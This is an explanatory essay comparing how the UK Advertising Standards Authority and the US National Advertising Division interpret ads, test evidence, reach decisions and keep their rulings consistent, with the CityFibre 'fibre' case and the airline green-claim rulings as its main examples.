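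The law lets decision-makers work out what an ad tells the average consumer without surveying people. Mr Justice Murray (2019) reviewed the cases on the average consumer, several of them from the EU's Court of Justice, in *Cityfibre Ltd, R (On the Application Of) v The Advertising Standards Authority*. In disputes about eggs and a cosmetics product, the Court of Justice told national judges to rely on the presumed expectations of an average consumer. If they had particular difficulty, they could use a poll or an expert's report for guidance. The EU directive behind the British rules added that the test is "not a statistical test". No set percentage of people has to misunderstand an ad for it to be misleading, and a decision-maker has to use judgment even when there is a survey.

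The average consumer still has to represent the real people an ad targets, so Murray contrasted this figure with legal inventions such as the reasonable person. Evidence about actual consumers can therefore help, but a survey does not show how the average consumer understands an ad if it questions the wrong people or changes what they know before questioning them.

Suppose a rival of Dorran asks 500 people, "Do you feel misled by an ad showing a large living room, when the company tested its heater only in a small bedroom?" Most would say yes, but the survey would be nearly worthless because the question reveals what the poster left out. A better survey would show the poster to people who might buy a heater, ask what they understand from it, and then ask what size of room they would expect the heater to warm. A second group could see the same poster without the photograph of the living room.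 If far more people in the first group expected the heater to warm a large room, the photograph probably caused the difference.

### The dispute over "fibre" broadband

The best-documented dispute about how the ASA uses consumer research concerns the word "fibre". Part-fibre broadband uses optical cable as far as a street cabinet and copper from there to the building, while full fibre uses optical cable all the way. At the time, full fibre could deliver up to 1,000 megabits per second, compared with up to 80 on Openreach's part-fibre network and 330 on Virgin Media's. Only 1.7% of UK premises could get full fibre, according to Ofcom's 2016 figures.

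CityFibre, which builds full-fibre networks, complained to the ASA in March 2017 that broadband companies were widely using the word "fibre" for part-fibre services. It said this confused customers and made it hard for full-fibre companies to stand out. The government said in its digital strategy that advertisers should use terms like "fibre" only for full fibre. The ASA began a review in April and asked the industry for evidence. It had doubts about all three of the main pieces of research it received or heard about.

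| Research | What it did | The ASA's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion Leader report, commissioned by CityFibre and two other full-fibre companies | Taught participants about the benefits of fibre, then explored how much it mattered to them | The sample was modest, and the teaching primed people to care about fibre, which they had generally ranked low beforehand |
| uSwitch poll | Asked visitors to a price-comparison site whether they felt misled by "fibre" ads for services that weren't full fibre; 72.3% chose "yes" | The question was leading, and the respondents were anonymous users of one website |
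| YouGov survey | Asked four questions about expected speeds and the meaning of "full fibre" | It did not ask about ads, and could not show whether people understood the questions |

The ASA still thought the Opinion Leader report was some evidence that consumers might be misunderstanding the ads, so it commissioned its own study from Define, a research firm.

Define interviewed 109 people in 11 UK towns and cities, all of whom chose their household's broadband, alone or jointly. Half had recently switched and half were thinking about it. Define screened out people who worked in the field and limited the number who were especially good with technology. The first 30 people kept a diary or researched packages online, then had 90-minute interviews. The other 79 had half-hour interviews without preparation, so Define could see their immediate reactions to the ads. Everyone looked at a set of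 broadband ads before the interviewer drew attention to the word "fibre".

Only seven of the 109 people fully understood fibre, including the difference between full fibre and part-fibre. About half knew that fibre was a type of cable. Others had vaguer ideas, and some thought it arrived by satellite dish. When people described an ad, they usually started with its creative elements, then the price, then selling points such as speed, and they rarely mentioned fibre. Many assumed that every big company offered it, and some thought a BT ad was offering it although the ad didn't use the word.

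At the end of the 79 shorter interviews, the interviewers explained the difference. Nine people didn't understand the explanation, and 21 understood it but weren't interested. It made sense to the other 49, many of whom could see for the first time why the type of fibre might matter. Even so, only about a third of participants could then tell the full-fibre ads from the others. Almost all said they were still satisfied with the broadband they had bought, although some heavy users thought they might want full fibre later if the price was acceptable.

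In November 2017 the ASA concluded that calling a part-fibre service "fibre" was unlikely to mislead consumers. People saw the word as a buzzword for modern, fast broadband, and it did not prompt them to act. But the ASA allowed companies to make only performance claims that suited their technology, and it barred part-fibre companies from implying that their service was the most technologically advanced on the market.

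CityFibre challenged the ASA in the High Court through judicial review, in which the court checks whether a body acted lawfully and rationally but does not decide the matter afresh. CityFibre first argued that the ASA had the wrong idea of the average consumer, who is meant to be reasonably well informed. It said that someone who doesn't know what fibre is can't be well informed about fibre broadband, so the indifference of Define's participants was irrelevant. If the ASA could rely on that indifference, CityFibre argued, advertisers would be free to misdescribe a product because many people knew little about it.

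Murray rejected this, holding that the ASA had to start with the ads' target audience and decide how much its average member knew about broadband, not how much that person ought to know. He found no authority for requiring extra knowledge of a product's features, and pointed out that such a requirement would lead parties in later cases to argue over which features counted. He also saw some merit in the ASA's reply that a person who understood the two kinds of fibre would be the least likely to be misled by the word "fibre".

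Second, CityFibre argued that the decision was irrational because the ASA had ignored the superiority of full fibre and misread its own research. Murray accepted for the purposes of the case that full fibre was technically better, but the ASA was asking what people understood by the word "fibre". He thought Define's three-point summary could have been better expressed, but the ASA had considered the whole report. It could also reasonably give less weight to the Opinion Leader research, since people who have just had a lesson on fibre know more than the average consumer. By the same logic, the people to whom Define had explained fibre no longer represented the average consumer, so their satisfaction with their past purchases was, strictly speaking, irrelevant.

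The court dismissed the claim in April 2019, and the ASA said the judgment vindicated its methodology. In the company's response, CityFibre (2019), chief executive Greg Mesch said it was still wrong to let consumers think that connections relying on copper were fibre. *ASA's fibre decision is hard to digest*, a post on the law firm Lewis Silkin's advertising blog, asked whether the ASA should reconsider its policy despite having won.

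There was a case for doing so. Murray decided only that the ASA was entitled to its conclusion, not that the conclusion was correct. Define's evidence that people weren't choosing broadband because of the word "fibre" is fairly convincing, but it is weaker evidence that the word did no harm. People who think every company sells the same fibre have no reason to look for a better kind, and the ads may have contributed to that belief. The legal definition of a transactional decision includes deciding not to act, so a customer who never enquires about full fibre could count.

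Asking people which words they notice in an ad would not reveal this effect. Define could have shown one group ads for "fibre" and another group the same ads with "part-fibre", both alongside an ad for a full-fibre service, and compared how many in each group wanted to know more about full fibre. It didn't do this. The result might still have favoured the ASA, because most participants cared little about the cable as long as their broadband worked.

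### When panellists project their own reading

If a panel rarely consults consumers, the average consumer in its legal test may reflect little more than its members' own reactions. Anyone who works on broadband disputes knows what full fibre is, but 102 of the 109 participants in Define's fibre research did not know the full details. A panellist who judged the public's understanding by their own would have been badly wrong.

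Preparing for a case can make the problem worse. By the time the Council rules, its members may have read the complaint, the advertiser's defence and the staff's recommendation. Like the people in the Opinion Leader study, they may then know too much to respond as ordinary customers would. A member who knows that an ad leaves something out can't easily imagine failing to notice the omission.

Twelve people are also too few to catch every common misreading. If one consumer in ten takes a false message from an ad, there is a 28% chance that none of 12 people picked at random will take it. The Council isn't a random sample, and its members are supposed to think about how other people would respond. That helps, but they can't consider a misreading that none of them thinks of.

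The usual reply is that a panel that publishes its reasons, and not just its verdict, gives others something to check. In the Shell ruling, the ASA made three claims about viewers: they knew that Shell was a high-carbon business, they did not necessarily know how much of its activity was lower-carbon, and they would understand what "low-carbon" meant. A survey could test all three. Campaigners also compared the ruling with the one on TotalEnergies and attacked the difference. CityFibre went further and used its own research to challenge the ASA's reading in court.

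This reply is good but limited, because outsiders can check only the readings they can see. When the ASA settles a case informally, its Council does not rule on what the ad meant, and only subscribers can read NAD's full decisions. Courts are also reluctant to substitute their own reading. Murray began from the established view that an expert body such as the ASA is best placed to judge whether an ad is likely to mislead.

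Publishing a reading of an ad also doesn't make it correct, and few people have the money to commission a survey to check it. The ASA could do some of this checking itself. Each year it could pick a few ads at random from the cases going to the Council and ask ordinary consumers, who know nothing about the complaints, what the ads tell them. If it kept the answers sealed until the Council had voted, it would learn how often the Council's reading of an ad matched that of real consumers.

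## How evidence is tested and a decision reached

Once the ASA or NAD has worked out what an ad claims, the advertiser must prove the claim. Both bodies decide mainly from documents that the two sides submit by set deadlines.

### A formal case at the ASA

Suppose Dorran refuses to change its heater poster and the ASA opens a formal investigation. Staff send the company a summary of the complaint and tell it which Code rules are relevant. They may also say whether they think the complaint is likely to succeed. Dorran has seven working days to reply. Staff can extend this in complicated cases, but rarely by more than five working days.

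Dorran's reply must contain its whole defence and all its evidence. Staff will normally accept later material only if Dorran couldn't reasonably have foreseen that it would be relevant. Under the ASA's procedures, Dorran must supply full copies of any research it relies on, highlight the relevant sections and explain why they matter. An abstract isn't usually enough, and Dorran must pay to translate any document that isn't in English. The complainant can send evidence too, but staff and the Council ignore it if the complainant won't let Dorran see it.

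Staff then compare the evidence with the claim. Dorran's bedroom test would be easy to assess. A clinical trial is harder, and staff can send it to an outside expert. The advertiser learns who the expert is and sees the report, while the complainant can ask for the expert's name and a summary.

In 2016, the ASA obtained formal expert reports in 12 of its 606 formal cases, or 2%, according to Paraskeva's *Independent Audit of the ASA's Commitment to Good Regulation* (2017), which the ASA had requested. Business representatives told Paraskeva that ASA staff lacked technical knowledge and that first drafts contained "many faults of fact".

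That first draft, called the **draft recommendation**, is the staff's proposed ruling. It describes the ad and the issues, summarises the arguments, and recommends upholding the complaint, upholding it in part or rejecting it, with reasons. Staff send it to Dorran and to the main complainant, who normally have five working days to comment. Errors in first drafts are less serious than they might seem because both sides can correct them at this stage, though only if they notice them. Dorran has to defend itself fully now, even if the draft is in its favour, because the Council might disagree with the draft.

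In exceptional circumstances, Dorran can also send the Council a summary of its arguments, typically limited to 1,000 words, and either side can ask one of CAP's industry panels for a non-binding opinion.

The Council decides the case on paper and never holds an oral hearing. It can accept the recommendation, reach a different decision or ask for more investigation. If Dorran loses, the ASA asks it to confirm that it will change or withdraw the poster. The ruling usually appears on the ASA's website within 14 calendar days of the Council's decision and stays there for five years.

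The poster can normally stay up until the ASA rules. The ASA can tell an advertiser to change or withdraw an ad sooner, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the ad is likely to harm the public.

### How the Council votes

If all 12 Council members vote, the eight lay members can outvote the four from the industry.

When Paraskeva observed the Council, it did most of its work online. Staff put about ten cases a week on a secure website on Thursday afternoon, members responded by Tuesday morning, and the chair signed off the results on Wednesday. Members couldn't see one another's comments before making up their own minds. If they all agreed, their shared view became the decision.

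If members disagreed, the chair usually discussed the case with the manager of the team that had investigated it. The chair considered how strongly members felt, and could accept the majority view or send the case for more discussion. Only a handful of cases a month reached a face-to-face meeting, usually because they were controversial, set a precedent or affected a whole sector. Any member could ask for a case to be discussed this way. The chair had a casting vote and used it about seven times a year.

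The ASA didn't tell the parties how the Council had voted, because it treats each ruling as the collective decision of all the members. Paraskeva thought there was a case for publishing the votes. She was also concerned about close votes when few members took part. A meeting needed only four lay and two industry members, and she found votes as close as five to three. Some of those cases could have gone the other way if the full Council had voted.

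### A Standard Track case at NAD

In a Standard case at NAD, the two sides exchange written arguments before NAD decides. The time limits below are the defaults in BBB National Programs' procedures, as revised in July 2025.

| Stage | Business days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser answers the complaint and supplies its evidence | 15 | 15 |
| Challenger replies | 10 | 25 |
| Advertiser gives its final response | 10 | 35 |
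| NAD meets one or both sides | 15 | 50 |
| NAD writes its decision | 20 | 70 |

Each written submission to the National Advertising Division (NAD) should be no longer than 20 pages, excluding exhibits, and NAD won't consider late submissions. NAD can usually choose whether to hold meetings, which can be in person, by phone or by video. If it meets with only one side, it tells the other. Neither side can introduce new evidence at a meeting unless NAD has asked for it.

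A case can go faster if the challenger gives up its right to reply, which also cancels the advertiser's final response unless NAD asks for more. If there are also no meetings, NAD could finish in about 35 business days. A case takes longer when NAD asks one side for more data, because that side has six business days to provide it and the other has six more to respond. NAD and the parties can also agree to extend the deadlines. The lawyer Amy Mudge estimates that a full case might take six months, which suggests that delays are common.

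If NAD finds against the advertiser, the company has five business days to say whether it will comply or appeal to NARB. Its reply can include up to half a page of comment but can't reargue the case.

### How long cases take

| Type of case | Time allowed | Starts when |
|---|---|---|
| NAD Fast-Track SWIFT | 20 business days | NAD sends the challenge to the advertiser |
| NAD Standard | 70 business days | The advertiser receives the complaint |
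| NAD Complex | 80 business days by default | The advertiser receives the complaint |
| ASA formal case about a misleading ad | 115 working days (target) | The ASA receives the complaint |

SWIFT is fast because it allows the parties little argument. The advertiser has ten business days to respond in five pages, and the challenger gets no reply. NAD then has ten business days to hold any meetings and decide. If it needs more data, it can take another ten.

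The ASA allows the most time for a case overall but gives the advertiser the least time to respond. Dorran would have seven working days for its defence and five to comment on the draft, compared with 25 business days for an advertiser's two submissions at NAD. Even with the Council's vote and two weeks for publication, the fixed stages of a formal ASA case add up to fewer than 30 working days. Most of the 115 days are for staff work and waiting. In 2017 each investigator typically had about 25 cases open and closed two or three a week, so the average case probably stayed with its investigator for eight to twelve weeks.

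The law firm Taylor Wessing found that ASA rulings published between 17 May and 16 August 2025 came an average of 167 days after the ad was published, compared with 170 days in the previous quarter. These averages don't show whether the ASA met its target of 115 working days (about 161 calendar days), because they include the time before anyone complained and cover cases about offence, some of which have a shorter target. The ASA's performance report is a better guide to punctuality. It shows that in 2025 the ASA met its 80% goal for five of its six types of complaint case, down from all six in 2024.

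For consumers, the time from publication to ruling matters more than whether the ASA met its target. After 167 days, a winter heater campaign has finished and the people it misled have bought their heaters, so a ruling can only affect the next campaign. Business representatives told Paraskeva that the ASA took until the end of September 2016 to resolve a complaint about a Christmas 2015 ad.

### Why the advertiser has to prove its claims

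The side that bears the **burden of proof** must produce the evidence, and loses if that evidence is missing or too weak. Under the Code, the advertiser bears the burden for any claim that objective evidence could prove. Business representatives complained to Paraskeva that this reversed the usual burden. She agreed that it did, but thought the reversal was right because advertisers put material in front of people who haven't asked for it.

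Requiring advertisers to substantiate their claims also saves the ASA a great deal of work. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a ruling against six Vodafone ads over a tagline that the ASA read as a comparison with other networks. Vodafone argued that the line was about its history in Britain, where it has operated since 1984. The ASA found that the ads didn't make this clear enough, and that references such as "London's Best Network" encouraged people to see a comparison. Vodafone couldn't substantiate that comparison, so the ASA could rule against it without testing every network in the country to find out which was best.

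The ASA published 298 formal rulings in 2025. If it had commissioned a £5,000 test for each one, the tests would have cost about £1.5 million, roughly four times as much as the cases themselves, and it would have had to wait for the results. Giving an advertiser seven working days to send its evidence is reasonable only because it should already have had that evidence before the ad appeared.

The burden of proof helps the panel only once it has decided what the ad means. Vodafone and the ASA disagreed mainly about how people would read the tagline, and no network data could have settled that.

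The rule is hard on advertisers whose claims are true but expensive to prove. A small company might make a heater that really does warm a large living room in ten minutes, but be unable to afford a proper test. Under the Code it can't make the claim, while a larger rival with an equally good heater can pay for the test and advertise the result. A ruling that a company hasn't substantiated a claim therefore doesn't mean that the claim is false. I would expect

  
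this to matter most for small companies, since a proper test costs the same however few heaters they sell.

An advertiser may have good data but not want a competitor to see its formula or sales figures. NAD lets the advertiser black out trade secrets in the challenger's copy, but the advertiser has to explain why they are confidential and provide a detailed summary of the data, methods and results. It can't hide research on how consumers understood the ad. NAD won't consider any of the challenger's data unless the advertiser can see it.

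This is a sensible compromise, but a competitor can't point out flaws in pages it isn't allowed to read, so NAD has to find them itself or consult an outside expert. Confidentiality is less of a problem at the ASA, where most complainants are members of the public who couldn't assess the data anyway.

### A jury and a staff of attorneys

At the ASA, staff investigate and the Council decides, while at NAD the attorneys do both. The attorneys read the submissions, may meet the parties to question them, and write a decision that sets out each side's position and NAD's reasons.

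The Council brings more people and backgrounds to each case. A lay member may notice that an ordinary shopper wouldn't know a technical term, and an industry member may recognise a sales trick. The lay majority also makes it harder for advertisers to control the result. But the members mostly work from a summary, and staff write the reasons before the Council votes. Eight members could support the same ruling for different reasons, and the published text would give only one set.

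NAD's attorneys know the evidence much better than the ASA's Council members do, and their written reasons are probably closer to the ones that led them to the decision. They can also ask a company to explain an odd result in its data. However, no separate group of lay people checks their reading of an ad unless someone appeals to NARB. NAD's method looks better for disputes over complicated laboratory tests, and the ASA's looks better for disputes over what a photograph implies, provided that Council members think for themselves.

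### Does the draft sway the jury?

Each Council member reads a recommended answer before voting, which may influence their vote. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The draft recommendation is the main document the Council receives, and staff choose which arguments to summarise and how much space to give them.

When Paraskeva examined the process, online cases could also come with a "Note to Council" that neither side saw. These notes typically contained background and reminders of the legal tests, and she thought the ASA could share nearly all of it. Staff had another chance to influence the result when the chair spoke with the investigating team's manager after a split vote.

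The best available evidence that members do disagree with staff comes from cases that staff wanted to close. In 2016, staff asked the Council to confirm that 258 cases needed no further investigation, and the Council asked for an investigation in 27 of them, or about 10%. This shows that members don't approve everything automatically. But staff had sent the Council these cases because they were marginal or sensitive, so disagreement was more likely than usual. Asking for an investigation is also easier than rejecting a finished draft.

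Neither Paraskeva nor the ASA's 2025 performance figures give a similar rate for formal rulings. According to Taylor Wessing's *Advertising Quarterly* (2025), the ASA published 71 rulings between 17 August and 16 November 2025 and upheld 94% of them in full. This doesn't show how often the Council follows staff recommendations, because staff can also recommend rejecting a complaint. A Council that followed every draft could therefore have a high or low uphold rate.

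Even an agreement rate would be hard to interpret. If the Council accepted 98% of staff's draft recommendations, its members might be deferring to staff, or staff might be good at predicting its decisions. Staff look up similar cases before writing a recommendation, so some agreement is inevitable.

Private voting helps catch some kinds of error. If each of 12 members independently had a 20% chance of noticing a mistake in a draft, there would be a 93% chance that at least one would notice it and could raise it. But if all 12 relied on the same staff summary and it left out an important fact, they might all miss it, and adding more members wouldn't help much.

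The ASA could measure the influence of the draft recommendation fairly easily. In 50 cases a year, it could give six randomly chosen members the usual papers and give the other six the same evidence and arguments without the recommendation. If 95% of the votes in the first group matched the recommendation but only 80% in the second did, the recommendation would be changing a substantial number of votes. If the two groups voted alike, there would be much less reason to worry about anchoring.

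### Using AI to speed up investigations

The ASA now uses AI in its formal casework as well as in screening online ads. In their 2025 annual report, ASA & CAP say that AI tools "now help speed up the formal investigation process" and that they plan more trials in 2026, but that the tools can't replace many of the subtle judgments staff make. The ASA's *Mid-year report 2025* lists using generative AI "to help process cases" among the objectives for 2026, along with changes to procedures and team structure.

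The ASA doesn't say in either report which tools it uses, what they do in an investigation, how much time they save or how often they make mistakes. A tool that finds the relevant page in a long study carries some risk, but an investigator can check the page. A tool that summarises the advertiser's defence or writes the recommendation could affect the draft that every Council member reads.

The published figures don't show whether AI has made investigations faster. The ASA published 112 formal rulings in the first half of 2025 and 186 in the second, and its average cost per formal case fell from £1,767 at mid-year to £1,227 for the full year. AI may have contributed, but so may the timing of cases already under way. The full-year cost was still 36% higher than in 2024, after adjusting for inflation.

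## Earlier rulings and the consistency of decisions

Neither the ASA nor NAD is bound by its past decisions, but both rely on them. An advertiser planning a campaign needs to know how far it can count on those decisions.

### What an earlier decision is worth

English and American courts have **binding precedent**, which means that once a higher court has settled a point of law, the courts below it must apply it. At the ASA and NAD, precedent is only **persuasive**. A panel may follow an earlier decision because the reasoning is good or because it wants to treat two advertisers equally, but it can depart from it. The ASA calls a Council ruling binding, but the ruling settles only the complaint about the ad in question.

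The ASA normally keeps rulings on its website for five years. CAP can go on citing them in its guidance after that, for as long as they are useful for teaching advertisers. CAP's online library also has more than 500 advice entries, which are much easier to use than the rulings themselves. The ASA's *Ensure your SAF themed ads can be cleared for take off*, for example, covers sustainable aviation fuel (SAF), jet fuel made from non-fossil sources such as waste oils. It tells advertisers to make the basis of a green claim clear, and warns that an unqualified claim can mislead if it omits significant information. The ASA applied the same rule against Virgin Atlantic in 2024.

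An advertiser can also ask CAP's Copy Advice team about an ad before publishing it, but the answer doesn't bind the advertiser or the ASA. If the team approved a new Dorran poster showing a small bedroom, and someone then complained that the bedroom looked twice its real size, the Council could still uphold the complaint. The Council can also change its own mind when it rules, even if it has already given staff a preliminary view of what an ad means.

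Past NAD decisions have their most explicit role on appeal to NARB. Under the BBB National Programs procedures, companies can cite earlier NAD and NARB decisions, including ones they never mentioned to NAD, but they can't add new facts. The NARB panel must use its own judgment and give NAD's findings no deference. NAD can also publicize "trends, principles and interpretations" drawn from its published cases, which is its nearest equivalent to CAP's guidance.

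NAD is much stricter when the same claim is challenged again. After a case closes, NAD won't normally accept another complaint that is materially similar. It reopens a case only in extraordinary circumstances, and considers whether the advertiser has complied, whether any new evidence was unavailable earlier, and whether that evidence would probably have changed the result. This spares an advertiser from defending the same claim against each competitor in turn. But it doesn't protect a different company that makes a similar claim, because NAD can review that company's ad afresh.

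### How the ASA has read airlines' green claims

The ASA has ruled on airlines' environmental claims often enough to show how persuasive precedent works. *Offsetting in the crosshairs*, a review by the law firm Burges Salmon, starts the series in 2020, when the ASA made Ryanair remove certain claims about its emissions. Rulings normally stay published for five years, a period that ended in 2025 for the Ryanair ruling, so anyone tracing the series now may need a law firm's summary to find where it began.

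The ASA found against the airline in every case below.

| Ruling | Claim | What the ASA thought people would understand |
|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa, March 2023 | "Connecting the world. Protecting its future" | Lufthansa's approach to flying protects the future of the world |
| Etihad, April 2023 | "a louder, bolder approach to sustainable aviation" | The claim to be sustainable covers Etihad's whole business |
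| Air France, December 2023 | "travel better and sustainably" | Flying with Air France is sustainable |
| Lufthansa, December 2023 | "Fly more sustainably" | Lufthansa offers a way to fly that does less environmental harm than other airlines |
| Virgin Atlantic, August 2024 | "100% sustainable aviation fuel" | For many listeners, the flight used only SAF; for a significant proportion, the fuel was completely sustainable |
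| Qatar Airways, July 2026 | "bulk offset the carbon emissions for your past and future flights" | Customers can fully offset the emissions from particular flights |
| Eurowings, July 2026 | "offsetting up to 100% of your carbon emissions per flight" | Customers can fully offset the emissions from particular flights |

The ASA treated the Lufthansa slogan of March 2023 and the Etihad and Air France claims as absolute environmental claims, which need a high level of proof. Lufthansa said its slogan was ambiguous and not clearly about the environment. The ASA disagreed because "Protecting its future" came straight after "Connecting the world" and lay across a picture of the globe.

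Etihad made a better argument, that people in aviation use "sustainable aviation" to mean a long-term process with many parts, and that its own part included an aspiration to reach net zero emissions by 2050. The ASA accepted that the industry might understand the phrase this way, but Etihad had advertised on Facebook to the general public. Neither of its ads mentioned 2050 or presented sustainability as an aspiration. One mentioned cutting back on single-use plastics and flying more efficient planes, but the ASA thought those steps fell far short of supporting the claim.

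In all three cases the ASA also found that no initiative or commercially viable technology would support the airline's claim. Climate Litigation Database's *ASA Ruling on Lufthansa*, an entry in an online collection of climate cases, reports this finding for Lufthansa, and the ASA repeated it for Etihad a month later. CMS's *Environmental claims continue to be a key focus area for the ASA*, a law firm's note, reports the same finding about Air France. This reasoning applies to every airline, whatever its ad looks like. In effect, no airline can call its flying sustainable until the technology changes, and a competent lawyer could have worked that out by the spring of 2023.

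#### Where the reading changed

The ASA's reading changed in December 2023, when Lufthansa's Google ad said "Fly more sustainably". The Climate Litigation Database's *ASA Ruling on Lufthansa complaint no 2 in 2023* shows that the ASA took "more" as a comparison with other airlines. Lufthansa told the ASA that the line referred to its Green Fares, an option on European flights. According to CMS, Lufthansa said these fares cut flight emissions by 20% through sustainable aviation fuel and offset the other 80%. The ASA accepted that the fares might reduce some of the harm, but the ad hadn't explained any of this.

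Lufthansa could not have justified "Protecting its future" by adding a footnote, because no airline had the technology to make the claim true. But it could perhaps have justified "Fly more sustainably" by naming the fare and saying what it was being compared with.

The Virgin Atlantic case was harder, because the phrase in dispute was an official term. In 2022 the Department for Transport had run a competition for a transatlantic flight using "100% sustainable aviation fuel" (SAF). Virgin won it and advertised the flight on the radio in almost the same words. All the fuel on board was SAF, so the claim was literally true. But Virgin told the ASA that, under the most widely used international criteria, a fuel can qualify as SAF if its lifetime emissions are only 10% lower than those of ordinary jet fuel. Virgin's mixture contributed to a saving of 64%, which still left more than a third of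 the emissions, and the ad didn't mention them.

In the Virgin ruling, the ASA was more exact about who would misunderstand than it had been in the Etihad ruling, where it referred only to what "consumers" would understand. It accepted that many listeners would understand Virgin's ad correctly, but upheld the complaints because "a significant proportion" would not. It gave no figure for that proportion. It also chose a milder remedy, telling Virgin to explain the fuel's environmental impact in future ads that mentioned SAF.

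The lawyers at Lewis Silkin thought the Virgin ruling was wrong, writing that the aircraft "was fuelled with SAF and nothing but SAF". That is true, but it doesn't answer the ASA's objection. Listeners who have never heard of SAF as a category will take "100%" and "sustainable" in their ordinary sense, and the ASA had already refused to assume that Etihad's audience knew the industry's definitions. The Virgin ruling follows fairly naturally from the Etihad one, and is harsher only in that Virgin was telling the truth and using the government's own term.

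By July 2026 the argument had moved on to offsetting, in which a passenger pays for projects elsewhere that are supposed to cancel out a flight's emissions. Eurowings did not defend its ad and said it had removed the claims. Qatar Airways sent the ASA its calculation methods and certificates showing that it had used up its carbon credits, so nobody could claim them again. The ASA accepted that Qatar had a working scheme, but said this didn't prove that the scheme would fully offset a particular flight. It used much the same reasoning against Eurowings, since basing an optional payment on a flight's estimated emissions does not show that the money will remove them.

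The ASA named no earlier rulings in its decisions on Etihad, Virgin, Qatar or Eurowings. It cited rules in the codes and stated what consumers would understand. Readers have to compare the rulings to see which reasons came from earlier ones, and the ASA didn't say so when it departed from an earlier reading.

### "Number one" claims and test cases at NAD

Claims to be "number one" are the nearest American equivalent, because many companies make them in nearly the same words. Daniel Kaufman, one of the lawyers on the BakerHostetler podcast, lists them among NAD's themes for 2026. His colleague Amy Mudge considers the market-share data behind them about as complicated as evidence can be and still suit the Fast-Track. Deciding which market the claim covers is usually the difficult part.

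NAD decided that Nanit's "#1 baby monitor" claim covered more than video monitors, and that reading could guide later cases. Suppose Dorran enters the American market and calls its product the "#1 heater". A challenger could cite the Nanit decision and argue that Dorran must outsell oil-filled radiators and fan heaters too. If Dorran had written "#1 portable heater", it could reply that its ad, unlike Nanit's, named a category. Lawyers call this **distinguishing** a case, which means accepting the earlier decision but pointing to a difference that matters. NAD could accept either argument, since the Nanit decision doesn't bind it.

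Companies also bring cases to create precedents. Mudge says Procter & Gamble filed several Fast-Track challenges over TikTok's affiliate programme and got NAD's guidance on how affiliates should disclose their connections to brands. That guidance affects many companies that took no part in the cases. NAD also creates precedents through its own monitoring cases, which BBB National Programs says are partly meant to guide future advertising. It discusses its decisions at industry events too, and one of Mudge's clients felt "blindsided" when NAD talked about its case on a conference panel a few weeks after the client had lost.

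### Whether like cases get like answers

Consistency can mean at least three things: that a body decides similar cases alike, that its members agree about the same ad, or that its readings of ads match the public's. A body can do well on one and badly on another. If the ASA had always read "fibre" as full fibre, for instance, it would have decided similar cases alike but disagreed with most of the people in its own research about what the word meant.

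The results of the airline rulings are weak evidence that similar cases are decided consistently, and the reasons given are better evidence. Airlines have lost all ten cases, counting Ryanair, a further Etihad ruling from December 2023 reported in Bird & Bird's *Greenwashing in Aviation* (2023), and the ban on a Wizz Air ad reported in The Independent's *Wizz Air ad banned over claim 'greenest choice' claim*. But the Council upheld 90% of all the formal cases it decided in 2025. If each airline had a 90% chance of losing whatever its ad said, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten would lose.

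The Qatar and Eurowings rulings have nearly identical reasons, but they aren't independent decisions. The ASA found both ads with its AI-based monitoring system and handled them as part of one project on offsetting, so it is unsurprising that it read them the same way.

The ASA treated ordinary consumers differently in two unrelated cases. Qatar said it had aimed its LinkedIn ads at business travellers, companies with at least 200 employees and people in senior jobs. The ASA replied that Qatar had not excluded ordinary consumers, so their understanding counted. Yet in the Barclays case a year earlier, the ASA knew that ordinary consumers read *The Economist* and still judged the ad by what business clients would understand.

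The two rulings can reasonably be reconciled, since ordinary people can't hire an investment bank but can buy a Qatar Airways ticket and pay towards offsetting at the checkout. The ASA also thought all readers, including business readers, would take the offsetting claim to promise a lower environmental impact, so it might have ruled against the ad even if the audience had been narrower. But the ASA didn't compare the two cases in its Qatar ruling, so a company deciding how to advertise to businesses on LinkedIn has to work out the difference for itself.

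The Virgin and fibre decisions are harder to reconcile. In both, people misunderstood a technical term. The ASA allowed "fibre" because the word didn't seem to affect what people bought. Virgin made a similar argument, citing a survey in which sustainability accounted for only about 1.5% of people's choice of long-haul airline. The ASA still decided that many listeners would want an airline that was reducing its environmental impact, and that the missing information could affect their decisions.

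The 1.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it is an average. It could describe a public in which everyone cares slightly or one in which a few people care a lot, and the ad could easily affect those few. But a minority of heavy users in the fibre research also thought they might want full fibre later. The ASA was more willing to protect an interested minority from Virgin's claim than from the broadband companies' claims, and I don't think the published reasons fully explain why.

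### Whether panellists agree with one another

Some business representatives questioned the ASA's consistency before Paraskeva's 2017 audit, but a company that has just lost a case is not a neutral judge of its consistency. A better test would be to give several panellists the same ad and record their answers separately.

The Council's private votes come close to this, but the ASA kept them secret when Paraskeva examined the system, so outsiders had only rough clues to how members voted. The Council discussed two to six cases at each monthly meeting, which would be 24 to 72 a year, or 4% to 12% of the formal cases in 2016. Members may not have disagreed about all of these, and even a unanimous vote could partly reflect the staff recommendation they all received.

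Even a published agreement rate could mislead, because most complaints that reach the Council succeed. Imagine two members who each uphold 90% of cases at random without reading the papers. They would both uphold 81% of the time and both reject 1% of the time, so they would agree in 82% of cases. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called **Cohen's kappa**:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

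A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two real members agreed in 90% of cases, their kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is mediocre. If the test used harder ads, and each member upheld half of them, chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80. A useful test therefore needs plenty of ads that members could judge either way.

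NARB is more open about disagreement. A standard panel has five members and needs three votes to decide, and any member who disagrees can publish a dissent with the decision. Counting published dissents would give a minimum level of disagreement, since a member can vote against a decision without writing an opinion. The count would also cover only appealed cases, which are probably harder than average.

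Two bodies sometimes judge the same ad, and in the Virgin case they disagreed. Radiocentre consulted an outside expert before the ad aired and took care that it didn't call the airline's service sustainable. It was satisfied that the ad described only the fuel. The ASA then found the description of the fuel misleading. One case can't give a rate of disagreement, but it shows that a careful reviewer who knew the rules and took expert advice could fail to predict the Council's reading.

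### Whether the panel agrees with the public

Virgin's survey allows a direct comparison between the ASA's reading and the public's. Virgin commissioned it after the ASA had told it about the complaints, and asked people what they understood from the ad. Their answers about SAF's environmental impact were:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Better than ordinary jet fuel | 68% |
| The same as ordinary jet fuel | 15% |
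| Worse than ordinary jet fuel | 6% |
| No environmental impact at all | 11% |

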